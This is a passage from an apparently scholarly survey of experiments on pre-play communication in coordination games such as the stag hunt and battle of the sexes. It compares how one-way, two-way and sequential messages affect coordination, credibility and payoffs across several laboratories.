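Two cooperators earn 1,100 each, more than two stag hunters do. But a player always earns more by choosing hare than by cooperating, so joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, and joint stag is still the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Without stag, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a reason to exploit the other even though both would be better off cooperating.

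In its games with a cooperative strategy, the team found that players reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often with one-way messages than without messages, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. Devetag and Ortmann report in their survey that two-way messages eliminated coordination failure, without distinguishing between these games and the simple stag hunt. The abstract of *Communication in coordination games* makes that claim only for the simple stag hunt, and it is the better source because it is the team's own account of its data.

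The wording still leaves some doubt about what went wrong. Devetag and Ortmann point out that economists use "coordination failure" both for missing every equilibrium and for missing the payoff-dominant one. If the team meant missing the payoff-dominant equilibrium, players may have stayed at the safe one. If it meant missing every equilibrium, two-way messages sometimes left pairs mismatched as often as before. Either way, two-way messages did not help players as reliably as they did in the simple game.

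The extra action lets two players agree on something that neither has a reason to carry out. If both announce "cooperate" in the invented game, their announcements match but aren't self-committing, because a player who believes the partner's announcement can earn 1,200 by taking hares. If both take hares, they end up at the worse equilibrium with 800 each, even though they seemed to have agreed.

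A third possible announcement also gives the players more ways to disagree. With two announcements, there are four possible combinations, and two of them match. With three, there are nine, and three match, but only one of those is the agreement on stag that the players need. If one player announces "stag" and the other "cooperate", both have expressed goodwill but have no shared plan.

Even a small chance that the partner will cooperate makes stag less attractive. If that chance is *c* in the invented game, stag is worth choosing over hare only if the partner hunts stag with a probability of at least 0.8 + 0.4*c*. At *c* = 0.1, a player needs to be 84% sure of stag, so the chance of hare can be at most 6%. Once *c* exceeds one in seven, stag can't be the best reply, however the remaining probability is split between stag and hare. A player therefore needs assurance that the partner will neither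 choose hare nor try to cooperate.

Having a single sender avoids much of this. A receiver who believes the announcement "cooperate" has a reason to take hares, so a sender who thinks one step ahead will announce "stag" instead. The receiver also has only one proposal to consider. This would explain why one-way messages helped, but the experiment's main results can't confirm it. The best test would be to check how often both players in a pair announced "cooperate" and what they did next.

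The result limits a rule that Crawford draws from the two original experiments. He argues that one-way messages work best when players must take different roles to reach a desirable outcome, and that two-way messages work best when they do not have to. In the game with a cooperative strategy, players can reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium by choosing the same action, so two-way messages should work best under the rule, but they did not reliably help. The rule may hold only when players have nothing more tempting to announce than the equilibrium they are trying to reach.

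### The two original experiments side by side

The stag hunt column below covers only the simple game, and all the figures are those in Crawford's survey.

| Messages | Battle of the sexes: pairs that matched on either outcome | Stag hunt: pairs that reached joint stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | Virtually zero |
| One-way | 95% | 53% |
| Two-way, one round | 55% | 90% |
| Two-way, three rounds | 63% | Not reported |

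Success means any match in the battle-of-the-sexes column but only joint stag in the stag hunt column, even though joint hare is also an equilibrium. Protocols can therefore be compared within a column, but the 53% in one column and the 55% in the other don't show which group did better.

When both players in the stag hunt choose hare, each earns 800 points, which is 80% of the payoff from joint stag. When their choices differ, the hare player still earns 800 but the stag player earns nothing. Players averaged between 940 and 980 points with two-way messages and between 718 and 906 with one-way messages. The exact averages depend on how many of the pairs that failed to reach joint stag were mismatched. If more than about 27% of the plays with one-way messages ended in a mismatch, players averaged less than the 800 points each could have guaranteed by choosing hare.

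## Stag hunt experiments with other payoffs and group sizes

In the 1992 stag hunt experiment, both players chose stag in 53% of pairs after one-way messages and in 90% after two-way messages. A player who planned to hunt hare in that game had nothing to gain by announcing "stag". Later experimenters gave hare hunters a reason to mislead, varied the risk of hunting stag and enlarged the group. The benefit of messages varied across these experiments, and two laboratories got very different results with the same payoffs.

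### Aumann's argument

In the 1990 paper that contains the 9, 8, 7, 0 game, Robert Aumann argued that announcing "stag" gives a hunter's partner no information about what she will do. Suppose she has privately decided on hare. She gets 8 if her partner hunts stag and 7 if he hunts hare, so she wants him to hunt stag. If she had decided on stag, she would get 9 if he hunts stag and 0 if he hunts hare, so she would want him to hunt stag even more. If announcing "stag" makes him at all more likely to hunt stag, she should announce it in either case. In the earlier example, Ben needed an announcement at least four times as likely to come from a stag hunter as from a hare hunter. On Aumann's argument, it is equally likely to come from either, so Ben should be no more confident than before.

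In Farrell and Rabin's terms, "stag" is self-committing here, because a hunter who is believed has a reason to keep her word, but it is not self-signaling. Pat's announcement of "fight" in battle of the sexes is both self-committing and self-signaling. If Pat were going to the opera instead, Pat would want Chris to come there too, and so would not want Chris to believe the announcement.

Joseph Farrell had already replied in 1988, two years before Aumann's paper came out. In a passage that Charness quotes, he called the criticism compelling if a player chooses an action before sending a message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if the message comes first. A hunter who speaks before deciding has no plan to hide. If she announces "stag" and her partner believes her, she gets 9 from stag and 8 from hare, so she does better by keeping her word. Breaking it makes sense only if she is less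 than 7/8 sure that her partner will hunt stag. Charness considers both views internally consistent and thinks the answer depends on what players believe about each other.

Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still do a lot to help the hunters coordinate. They compare the hunters' situation to that of two firms discussing a cut in output. Each firm wants its rival to cut production whether or not it plans to do the same, so the proposal is not self-signaling. Antitrust law still discourages such conversations, and they think that experiments generally support the law. They also say that people seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than game theory suggests.

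### The Manchester experiment

Clark and colleagues tested the argument at the University of Manchester with 160 participants in eight sessions of 20. Participants sat at computers in two rooms, and over ten rounds each person played once against everyone in the other room. In half of the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose ___" at the same time. They were told in the instructions they did not have to keep to it. The team ran four sessions in autumn 1994 and repeated them in spring 1996, with similar results.

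All the games paid 1,000 each for joint stag and nothing for hunting stag alone. They differed in what hare paid, so each is named here after a hare hunter's payoff when the partner hunts stag. The 800 game has the 1992 payoffs. In the 900 game, a hare hunter gets 900 if the partner hunts stag and 700 otherwise, so Aumann's argument applies. The team later ran two more sessions with a 700 game, in which a hare hunter gets 700 if the partner hunts stag and 900 if the partner also hunts hare. A hare hunter in this game prefers the partner to hunt hare too, and so has a reason to announce "hare" honestly.

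| | 800 game | 900 game | 700 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to hunt stag | 80% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Joint stag, without messages | 2% | 5.5% | Not reported |
| Joint stag, with two-way messages | 70% | 18.5% | 19% |
| Mismatches, without messages | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| Mismatches, with two-way messages | 13.5% | 47% | 21% |
| Announcements of "stag" | 85.5% | 81% | 51.5% |
| Stag choices after both announced "stag" | 96% | 50% | 84% |

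(The 19% follows from the mismatch rate and from the overall share of stag choices, 29.5%, which Martin Sefton gave to Charness.)

Without messages, play settled on hare in both the 800 and the 900 game. With messages, participants announced "stag" about equally often in the two games but followed through far less often in the 900 game. Both players announced "stag" in 148 pairings of the 800 game and both then hunted it in 137 of them, compared with 32 of 130 in the 900 game. After such an exchange in the 900 game, each player hunted stag about half the time and both did so about a quarter of the time, as would be expected if they had chosen independently.

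Messages raised the average payoff in the 800 game from about 684 points to about 886. In the 900 game, they lowered it slightly, from about 649 to about 638. There, more pairs chose stag together, but the share of mismatched pairs grew by more, and the stag hunter in a mismatched pair earned nothing.

The incentive that Aumann described is also visible in the payoffs. When the partner had announced "stag" in the 900 game, a hare hunter could expect about 799 points after announcing "stag" and about 756 after announcing "hare", a gain of about 43 points from the false announcement. The chance that a partner would hunt stag never came near the 87.5% above which hunting stag earns more, so the most profitable plan was to announce "stag" and always hunt hare. Many people did something like this. Among those who announced "stag" and then hunted hare, only 26% in the 900 game had just heard their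 partner announce "hare", which could explain the switch, compared with 75% in the 800 game.

Taken literally, though, Aumann's argument implies that messages should have no effect. In the 900 game, they raised the share of stag choices from 19% to 42%. The team found that an increase of this kind was unlikely to be due to chance, but its tests treated the people in a session as independent when they had been learning from one another for ten rounds. The close agreement between the 1994 and 1996 sessions is better evidence that the effect was real.

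The 900 game differs from the 800 game in risk as well as in the motive to mislead, since a player needs to be 87.5% confident that the partner will hunt stag, instead of 80%, before doing the same. The higher threshold could have discouraged people even if they had found the announcements just as credible. But it can't fully explain the fall from 70% to 18.5%, because players in the 900 game who had exchanged promises of stag were far more likely to break them, and a partner's broken promise would make a player sceptical of the next one. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall came from each change.

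### When honest messages lead to hare

In the 700 game, only about 19% of pairs reached joint stag, while about 60% ended up at joint hare. This game requires the least confidence that the other player will hunt stag, and messages should have worked best in it if a motive to mislead were the only obstacle. Participants mostly kept their agreements, in 18 of the 25 pairings where both announced "stag" and in 21 of the 22 where both announced "hare". The share announcing "stag" fell from 65% in the first round to 45% in the last.

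Given how others behaved, a player who announced "hare" and then responded sensibly could expect about 880 points, compared with about 856 after announcing "stag". When both players announced "hare", each was almost certain to earn 900. A player who tried for 1,000 had to hope that the partner would also announce "stag" and then play it. Clark and colleagues calculate that announcing "stag" would have been the better choice if both playing hare had paid less than about 850 and behaviour had stayed the same. They suggest that the small difference in payoff between the two equilibria gave people too little reason to try for the better one.

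This result comes from one session with messages and one without, so it warrants more caution than the comparison between the 800 and 900 games. Still, it suggests that a message can help both players settle on the worse equilibrium even when the listener learns a great deal from it about what the speaker will do.

### The Barcelona experiment

Charness tested Aumann's argument in Barcelona before he knew of the Manchester experiment. He used one-way messages and three versions of Aumann's game, with the payoffs multiplied by ten. The versions differed only in the payoff for hunting stag alone, which was 50, 10 or 0. Hunting stag therefore had the higher expected payoff only if the probability that the partner would also hunt stag was above 2/3, 6/7 or 7/8, respectively. In all three versions, a hare hunter earned 10 more if the partner hunted stag, so senders who planned to hunt hare had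 a motive to say they would hunt stag.

Senders announced "stag" 95% of the time, and in 282 of those 315 pairings both players then chose stag. Across the three versions, the rate of joint stag was 84%, 88% and 86% with messages, compared with 21%, 13% and 17% without them. The increase from 17% to 86% was in Aumann's own game, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that messages convey nothing. The similar results across the three versions also suggest that risk alone does not determine how well messages work.

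A possible explanation is that people in Barcelona felt bound by a handwritten slip. To check, Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips. Mutual cooperation paid each player 90, while defecting against a cooperator paid 120. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time and followed through on only 12% of those announcements. The slips therefore did not keep most senders honest when lying paid more, though they may still have encouraged honesty in the stag hunt, where a sender who expects to be believed earns more by telling the truth.

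Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing, using the version in which a lone stag hunter gets 10. Senders recorded their action before they received the message slip, and everyone knew this. Both players chose stag 38% of the time, compared with 88% when the message came first and 13% with no messages. Of the six groups, two hunted stag almost all the time, two soon turned almost entirely to hare, and two still had a mix of both choices after ten rounds. Because the groups varied so much, his most cautious test could not distinguish the action-first results from those without messages, though other tests suggested a small difference. The wording of the message also changed, from "I intend to play" to "I indicate that my play is", but that seems too small a change to explain the gap of 50 percentage points between the action-first and message-first results.

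When senders chose their action before their message, 95 of 180 chose hare, and 63 of those 95 (66%) announced "stag" anyway. When the message came first, only 30 of 330 chose hare, and 19 of those 30 (63%) had announced "stag". Senders who hunted hare were thus about equally likely to announce "stag" in both treatments, but far fewer senders hunted hare when the message came first. This fits Farrell's reply well. Speaking first seems to have worked mainly by giving undecided senders a reason to hunt stag, and much less by helping receivers tell stag hunters from hare hunters. Thirty senders are not many, however, and some of them may have meant what they announced and then lost their nerve.

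### Why the two laboratories disagree

Charness later ran extra sessions with the payoffs from other experiments. With the Manchester 900 game's payoffs, every sender announced "stag" and both players chose stag in 84% of pairs. In Manchester, with the same payoffs and two-way messages, the figure was 18.5%, so the payoffs cannot explain the gap.

The obvious remaining difference is the number of players who send messages. Charness suggests that simultaneous messages may require more complicated inferences and so make "stag" less credible. This is partly plausible. In the 1992 game, hearing "stag" from the partner was reassuring. In an Aumann-type game, a player who hears it can discount it because anyone would say so, and exchanging messages may make both players notice that they had the same motive to say it. That would explain why a second message adds little, but it is less clear why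 it does so much harm, since a one-way sender has the same motive.

Other differences may matter as much. Participants wrote their messages by hand in Barcelona and typed them in Manchester. Barcelona participants were also paired within groups of six, where a few early successes can quickly spread to everyone, while Manchester participants met a new partner each time in sessions of 20. The Barcelona students may also have been more willing to trust each other from the start. Without messages, they chose stag 29% of the time in Aumann's game, compared with 19% in the Manchester 900 game, although choosing stag requires the same confidence in one's partner in both games.

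A modest difference in trust could produce a large difference in outcomes. With the 900-game payoffs, Barcelona senders who announced "stag" followed through 89% of the time, just above the 87.5% needed to make stag the better choice for receivers. At 80%, receivers would have done better to hunt hare, and senders who noticed this would have had reason to switch too. In the action-first treatment, groups with identical rules and payoffs ended up at opposite extremes, which is some evidence of this kind of tipping. The two laboratories may have started on different sides of such a tipping point.

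Running one-way and two-way messages in the same laboratory with Aumann-type payoffs would settle the matter. If two-way messages also brought more than 80% of pairs to joint stag in Barcelona, the participants or the procedure would explain the difference. If they brought fewer than 20%, the cause would be the second message itself. Clark and colleagues also propose changing the wording of the message. "I want you to choose stag" expresses only a wish, while "I intend to choose stag" makes a promise, so a difference between their effects would show how much honesty contributes.

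### Messages in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) tested one-way messages in a stag hunt and two other games at the University of Pittsburgh. Groups of 20 played ten rounds of each game, and no one met the same partner twice in the same game. In some sessions there were no messages, in some there were one-way messages from the second round on, and in others one player learned what their partner had done in the previous round against someone else.

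Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt paid 70 each for joint stag, 55 for hare whatever the partner did, and 10 for hunting stag alone. Hunting stag was therefore the better choice only if a player was at least 75% confident that the partner would too. A player who planned to hunt hare gained nothing by persuading the partner to hunt stag, so Duffy and Feltovich count "stag" as a self-signaling message and predicted that people would believe it. After a "stag" message, 92% of senders and 98% of receivers hunted stag. The share of pairs that reached either equilibrium rose from 51% without messages to 84% with them, and the reported shares imply that joint stag rose from about 36% to 76%. When players instead learned about their partner's previous action, joint stag reached about 59%, so messages helped more in this game.

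Chicken is closer to battle of the sexes, because its two pure equilibria require the players to take different roles. In each, one player defects and gets 80 while the other cooperates and gets 50. Each player gets 40 if both defect and 70 if both cooperate. A sender who announces "defect" and is believed should get the better role, much as Pat does by announcing "fight". But one-way messages raised the share of pairs that took different roles only from 47.5% to 53%. Most senders announced "cooperate", and even among those who announced "defect", 57% cooperated. Receivers who heard "cooperate" cooperated 62% of the time, although defecting would have earned them 10 more if the sender was telling the truth.

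Mutual cooperation probably attracts players because it pays 140 in total, compared with 130 in either equilibrium, and splits the total equally. In battle of the sexes, players who fail to take different roles get nothing, so they have no comparable compromise. The 95% coordination rate in the 1989 experiment therefore depended partly on those zero payoffs. This matters for Crawford's rule that one-way messages work best when players must take different roles, much as the cooperative strategy mattered for the other half of his rule.

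In the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma, messages raised cooperation from 22% to 40%, and 51% of senders who announced cooperation followed through, compared with only 12% in Barcelona. A sender who lied to a cooperative partner gained 10 points in Pittsburgh and 30 in Barcelona, while one who kept their word with an uncooperative partner lost 30 and 60 points. The laboratories differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that many people will keep their word if they lose little by doing so. This could make an announcement of "stag" informative in Aumann's game, where a hare hunter gains only one point when the partner hunts stag, because some hare hunters may prefer admitting their choice to lying for so little. In the Barcelona action-first treatment, a third of the senders who had chosen hare admitted it.

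### Groups of nine

Blume and Ortmann extended the question to larger groups, with nine players who all sent messages. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7, and everyone did best if all chose 7. In the minimum game, a player's payoff in dollars was

0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.1 × (own number).

If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30. A player who chooses 1 gets $0.70 whatever the others do, so 1 is like hare in the 1992 game. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. If the others choose only 1 or 7, choosing 7 is worth the risk only when there is at least a 50% chance that they all choose 7. A player with one partner must therefore be at least 50% sure that the partner will choose 7, while a player with eight others who choose independently must be about 92% sure of each, because 0.92⁸ ≈ 0.5.

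Without messages, about 80% of players chose 7 in the first round. If players choose independently at that rate, the other eight players in a group will all choose 7 only about 17% of the time. In three of the four sessions, somebody chose 1 in the first round, and the other players soon chose lower numbers. By the end, no session had a majority choosing 7.

In eight other sessions, all nine players sent a number before each of the eight rounds, and a screen showed how many had sent each number. Messages made no clear difference to first-round choices, since about 80% again chose 7. They helped in later rounds, when players kept choosing high numbers instead of moving to lower ones, and six of the eight sessions ended with a majority at 7. Earnings are a better measure of success than the majority's choice, because one low choice hurts everyone. Players could earn at most $10.40 over the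 eight rounds, and session averages ranged from $4.23 to $4.90 without messages and from $3.90 to $10.40 with them.

Only one session with messages earned the full amount, and one did worse than any session without them. In the two sessions that failed to reach a majority at 7, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number, while others announced 1 and chose it. Once people have seen announcements of 7 followed by a low minimum, later announcements of 7 reassure them less.

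The median game was less risky because payoffs depended on the middle choice, so one low player could not spoil the outcome for everyone. Players also had less reason to exaggerate. A player planning to choose 4 did best with a median of 5 and would earn less by pushing it up to 7. In the minimum game, the same player would be content for everyone else to choose 7. Messages nevertheless helped in both games. In the median game, a majority chose 7 by the end of two out of eight sessions without messages and seven out of eight with them. Blume and Ortmann conclude that risk and the lack of self-signaling messages can weaken communication without making it useless.

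They did not compare one speaker with nine speakers. Charness mentions a 1999 experiment by Roberto Weber and colleagues that varied the share of the group who spoke at the same time in a minimum game. Coordination improved as more people spoke. This agrees with the advantage of two-way messages found in 1992, since a player in such a game needs to be sure of what every other player will do.

### When a second message helps

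Two-way messages have an advantage only if a single announcement leaves many players unconvinced, as it did in the 1992 game. In Pittsburgh, a player who chose stag alone still earned something, and over a third of pairs reached joint stag without messages. Receivers there followed nearly every announcement of "stag". In Barcelona, 86% of pairs reached joint stag in Aumann's game with one-way messages, so a second message could have added at most 14 percentage points.

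The second announcement must also be believable, which depends on how much a hare hunter gains when the partner hunts stag. With two-way messages in Manchester, both players hunted stag in 70% of pairs when that gain was zero and in 18.5% when it was 200 points. Aumann's reasoning implies that any gain destroys credibility. If people dislike lying, however, messages should stay mostly credible until the gain is large enough to outweigh that dislike. Testing two-way messages at several gains between 0 and 200 points would help decide between these views.

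Risk is hard to separate from the motive to mislead, because raising a lone hare hunter's payoff increases both. *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011) has the same problem. One player knew whether the pair faced a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma and could send a message to a partner who knew only the odds. Messages benefited the informed player only in the less risky of two versions of the stag hunt, where choosing stag required 40% confidence that the partner would too, instead of 67%. But "stag" was also self-signaling only in that version. Charness avoided the problem by changing only the lone stag hunter's payoff, and found that risk made little difference. His result applies to one-way messages, though, and a player who must judge two announcements may react differently.

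Finally, players must want to propose joint stag. The Manchester 700 game met the condition on honesty but still ended mostly in joint hare, because joint hare paid 90% as much as joint stag. In the 1992 game, joint hare paid 80% as much, and most players thought the higher payoff from joint stag was worth trying for.

The 1992 payoffs satisfy all of these conditions, but the size of the advantage is uncertain even there. Charness obtained Cooper and colleagues' complete data and found that one-way messages produced 65% joint stag in the first 11 rounds and 53% in the last 11. In his own ten-round sessions with the same payoffs, one-way messages produced 72%. Clark and colleagues got 70% over ten rounds with two-way messages. The last two figures come from different laboratories, so they can't rank the protocols, but they differ by only two points, compared with the 37-point gap that Cooper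 and colleagues found.

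## Later battle-of-the-sexes experiments: private preferences, turn-taking and requests

In the 1989 battle-of-the-sexes experiment, 95% of pairs matched when one player could announce an action, and 55% did when both announced at once. The number of speakers could have caused this gap, but so could other features of the two-way treatment. Players spoke at the same moment, so neither could answer the other, and they could say little beyond the name of an action. Later experimenters varied the timing and content of messages, and some studied players who did not know how much their partner minded giving way.

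### When players know only their own preferences

Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, report an experiment with 144 students at the University of York. In terms of the earlier story, Pat prefers the fight, Chris prefers the opera, and both know this. Meeting at one's own favourite pays 1 point, worth £1, and a mismatch pays nothing. Meeting at the other's favourite pays 0.65 with probability 60% and 0.9 with probability 40%. The computer draws this payoff separately for each player in each round and shows it only to that player. Players have a strong preference if they draw 0.65, because giving way costs them 35 pence, and a weak one if they draw 0.9, because it costs them 10 pence.

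The messages were about these numbers. In the one-way treatment, the computer chose one player at random to announce either 0.65 or 0.9, truthfully or not. In the two-way treatment, both players made this announcement at the same time. In a third treatment, nobody sent messages. Each treatment had 48 students in six groups of eight, who played 20 rounds and changed partners at random within their group.

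A single honest message is enough for a pair to earn the highest possible total. If the sender has a weak preference, the pair should meet at the receiver's favourite, which pays them 1.9 in total whatever the receiver's number is. If the sender has a strong preference, they should meet at the sender's favourite. This pays more in total than the receiver's favourite if the receiver has a weak preference, and the same if the receiver's preference is also strong. Players who followed this rule would always match and earn 0.905 each on average.

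The rule gives senders with a weak preference a reason to lie. They get 0.9 by telling the truth and 1 by claiming a strong preference, if the receiver believes them. Honest one-way talk is therefore not an equilibrium for people who care only about money, though it can be one for people who would give up more than 10 pence to avoid lying.

With two-way messages, honesty can be an equilibrium even for purely selfish players, because a player who falsely claims a strong preference may meet a partner who also claims one, and then neither has a reason to yield. The experiment's parameters only just satisfy the condition for this equilibrium. If everyone else follows it, a player with a weak preference expects a payoff of about 0.729 from honesty and 0.727 from lying.

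About 80% of announcements were true, 81% in the one-way treatment and 78% in the two-way treatment. The temptation to lie made surprisingly little difference. Senders with a weak preference, who could gain from lying, told the truth 79% of the time, compared with 82% for senders with a strong preference, who could only lose by lying. Most weak-preference senders who lied then chose their own favourite, which is consistent with a selfish motive. Most strong-preference senders who lied chose the receiver's favourite, so they may have been generous or confused.

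### How honest players can fail to agree

Honest reports show which player should yield only when the players' numbers differ. When the numbers are the same, which happens in 52% of pairs with these probabilities (0.6² + 0.4²), both players have an equally good claim and the reports don't help them decide who should yield.

In the honest equilibrium, players with equal numbers then randomise. If giving way pays *v*, each insists on their own favourite with probability 1/(1 + *v*), which is 61% when both preferences are strong and 53% when both are weak. These pairs match a little under half the time. Pairs with different numbers always match, so the overall match rate is 73%.

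Cabrales and colleagues report outcome counts that can be used to check this account. The table shows the share of pairs that matched when the players' true numbers were the same and when they differed.

| | No messages | Two-way, both honest | Two-way, at least one false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers differed | 56% | 80% | 52% |
| Numbers were the same | 50% | 52% | 67% |

Compared with pairs that had no messages, honest pairs matched much more often when their numbers differed, but hardly more often when their numbers were the same. Pairs with false reports showed the opposite pattern. If both players have a strong preference and one claims a weak one, their reports differ and the pair has a way to decide. If only one has a strong preference, a lie can make the two reports the same. Overall, honest pairs matched 64% of the time and the others 60%, so honesty alone did little to improve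 coordination. The last column is harder to interpret than the comparison between the first two, because people who lie may differ from honest people in other ways.

Players with equal numbers would both gain from more talk. Two players with strong preferences expect only 0.39 each from randomising, while even the one who gives way in a match gets 0.65. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2020) study what happens if players can always send more messages to escape such an outcome. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if no such renegotiation would make both players better off. In communication-proof equilibria, players never mismatch, and they reveal only which option they prefer, not how strongly. The match is therefore not generally the most efficient one.

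The York payoffs show why information about the strength of players' preferences gets lost. Suppose that players with equal reports toss a fair coin to decide who yields, so that every pair matches. A player with a weak preference now expects 0.92 from reporting it honestly and 0.97 from claiming a strong one, because the coin removes the risk of a mismatch that had discouraged exaggeration. If everyone claims a strong preference and every pair tosses the coin, each player earns 0.875 on average. That is below the 0.905 available with full honesty but far above the 0.67 that players expect in the honest two-way equilibrium, because avoiding a mismatch matters much more in this game than finding the better of the two matches.

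The players can replace the coin toss with simultaneous messages. Each sends 0 or 1 at random, with matching digits meaning the fight and different digits the opera. As long as one player picks each digit half the time, the other can't change the odds. Simultaneous messages can thus break the symmetry if the players already share a convention for reading them. Students who could report only 0.65 or 0.9, to partners they couldn't identify, had little chance to develop such a convention.

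### What one-way and two-way messages earned

The payoffs below follow from the experimenters' counts of outcomes, and the predictions assume honest messages.

| Messages | Pairs that matched | Average payoff per player | Predicted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Two-way | 63% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| One-way | 69% | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Players earned more with one-way messages than with two-way messages, as in 1989, but the gap was about 6 pence a round instead of the predicted 23. The evidence for the gap is fairly weak. The p-value for the difference in payoffs was 0.078 over all 20 rounds, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and 0.037 in the last ten. Players did clearly better with either kind of message than with none.

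The one-way treatment fell short mainly because many receivers refused to give way. When a sender claimed a strong preference, 81% of receivers with a weak preference chose the sender's favourite, but only 66% of those with a strong preference did. The remaining third of receivers with a strong preference chose their own favourite, even though they could not send a message to warn the sender.

Receivers who followed the message did better than those in 1989, who gained little or nothing from one-way messages. In York, senders averaged about 0.64 and receivers about 0.60, both above the 0.56 from two-way messages. Receivers did better partly because they lose less by giving way in this game, and partly because senders with a weak preference usually admitted it and let the receiver have the better outcome.

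In larger groups, the sender can still take the whole gain from communication. Agranov's *Communication in Games* describes an experiment by Feldhaus and Stauf in which one of three people had to do a costly task for the group. One member could say beforehand whether they would volunteer. Most senders said they would not, and one of the other two usually stepped in. Average payoffs rose slightly, and the whole increase went to the sender.

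### Taking turns

If Chris can answer Pat's proposal before they choose, both can speak without ending in deadlock. David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn make a related point about cooperation in repeated games. A sender has to believe that the receiver understood the proposal and means to follow it, and the receiver has to believe that the sender believes this. Cooper and Kühn argue that players can't reach such an agreement in a single round of simultaneous messages, and they expected sequential messages to make it easier.

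*The power and limits of sequential communication in coordination games* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2019) develops a theory of when such communication should work and tests it in the laboratory. The experiments compare several protocols, including one in which players take turns writing whatever they like. The theory rests on the "feigned-ignorance principle", according to which players ignore the conversation unless it ends in an agreement that leaves both at least as well off as they would have been without it.

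In battle of the sexes with match payoffs of 2 and 1, each player expects 2/3 from the mixed equilibrium. Agreeing to the partner's favourite gives a player 1, so even the player who gives way gains from an agreement. In chicken, the player who gives way can lose from one. In Duffy and Feltovich's version, a player who cooperates gets 50 if the partner defects and 70 if the partner cooperates, while a player who defects gets 40 or 80 respectively. In the mixed equilibrium, each player defects half the time and expects 60. A player asked to cooperate while the other defects would get only 50 by agreeing, and so does better to feign ignorance.

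The theory implies, as He and colleagues point out, that raising the players' payoffs can make them worse off. If mutual cooperation in this game of chicken paid only 40, players who failed to agree would expect 48 each from the mixed equilibrium. The player who gives way would therefore accept 50, and the two would average 65 by agreeing on who defects. If mutual cooperation pays 70, the mixed equilibrium is worth 60 to each player, so neither accepts 50 and both end up with an expected 60.

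Simin He and colleagues report strong experimental support for the prediction that communication works in battle of the sexes and fails in chicken. Simin He's doctoral thesis, *Cooperation, coordination and competition* (2017), calls sequential communication "very effective" in battle of the sexes and ineffective in chicken. The prediction also fits the small effect of one-way messages in Duffy and Feltovich's chicken experiment.

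Turn-taking may work for much the same reason as having one sender, because it puts the players in different positions. If Pat proposes the fight and Chris has the only reply, Chris should accept, since a payoff of 1 is better than 2/3. If Pat can reply once more, Chris can reject the fight and propose the opera, and Pat then faces the same choice. Whoever makes the last proposal that the other can still accept has the advantage. In an open-ended chat, no one may be in that position, but either player can still end the disagreement by accepting the other's proposal.

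It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from taking turns, because players in that protocol could also write freely. They could give reasons, suggest a coin toss or appeal to fairness, which the 1989 players could not do. An experiment could isolate the effect of timing by having players announce actions from the original short list, in turns in one treatment and simultaneously in another.

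### Intentions, requests and free conversation

In battle of the sexes, a player can propose meeting at the fight by stating an intention ("I will go to the fight") or making a request ("Please come to the fight"). Wang and Flannery compared these two kinds of message in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game similar to battle of the sexes. Pairs exchanged limited messages before choosing. In one treatment, senders named the action they intended to take, and in the other, they named the action they wanted their partner to take.

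In the stag hunt and the game similar to battle of the sexes, people behaved much the same whether messages were requests or statements about what the sender would do. In the prisoner's dilemma, people asked for cooperation more often than they promised it, and they were more likely to act differently from their message when it was a request. This makes sense if people dislike lying, because a player who asks a partner to cooperate and then defects has been selfish but has not broken a promise.

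Clark and colleagues suggested that a difference in behaviour between the two wordings would show how much honesty contributes. Behaviour in the stag hunt was similar under both, which suggests that the promise added little. This would be stronger evidence against a role for honesty if a hare hunter in that game had a reason to mislead, as in Aumann's version, because a request is about as believable as a promise when nobody gains from a false "stag".

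Changing how much people can say seems to have larger effects than changing the form of a short message. Agranov describes a 2020 experiment by Hu and colleagues on battle of the sexes with private preferences. Players tended to exaggerate how much they cared, but when their messages differed, they still most often met at the favourite of whoever had reported the stronger preference. Free conversation raised the coordination rate to 85% and nearly doubled payoffs, much more than restricted messages did.

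Free conversation may help partly because it lets people say how they feel about a plan as well as what the plan is. Wang and Houser found that people considered both when they chose in a game where the players had no disagreement to settle. Restricted messages that let people express both worked as well as free conversation, while messages that let them express only one worked less well.

### What this changes in the 1989 result

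The York experiment weakens the idea that the number of speakers explains the 1989 gap. Both players spoke simultaneously in every two-way pair, yet honest pairs matched 80% of the time when their reports pointed to one outcome and 52% when they did not. With one-way messages, pairs matched 69% of the time in York, compared with 95% in 1989, so having a single speaker did not guarantee success either.

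The difference in message content plausibly explains that drop. Senders in 1989 could name an action, which the receiver only had to go along with, but York senders could name only a payoff, so the receiver had to work out which action it implied and whether the sender would expect them to give way. By giving way, York receivers gave up a smaller share of the best payoff than the 1989 receivers probably did, which would otherwise have made them more likely to follow. The private information may also have mattered, because a receiver with a strong preference could suspect that the sender's was weak. Rerunning the York game with messages that name actions would separate these explanations.

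The evidence so far suggests that one-way messages did well in 1989 because they gave each pair a single proposal that either player would rather accept than risk a mismatch. Two-way messages can also produce a single proposal if they happen to differ in a useful way or if one player can answer the other. Simultaneous announcements of actions seldom do so in battle of the sexes.

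## A model of limited reasoning that covers both games

So far the two games have needed separate explanations. In battle of the sexes, a single speaker avoids conflicting proposals, while in stag hunt, two speakers can reassure each other. Ellingsen and Östling explain both effects with the level-k model of how people reason in an unfamiliar game, which Crawford also used. In this model, each player expects the partner to reason one step less than they do.

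### How each level decides

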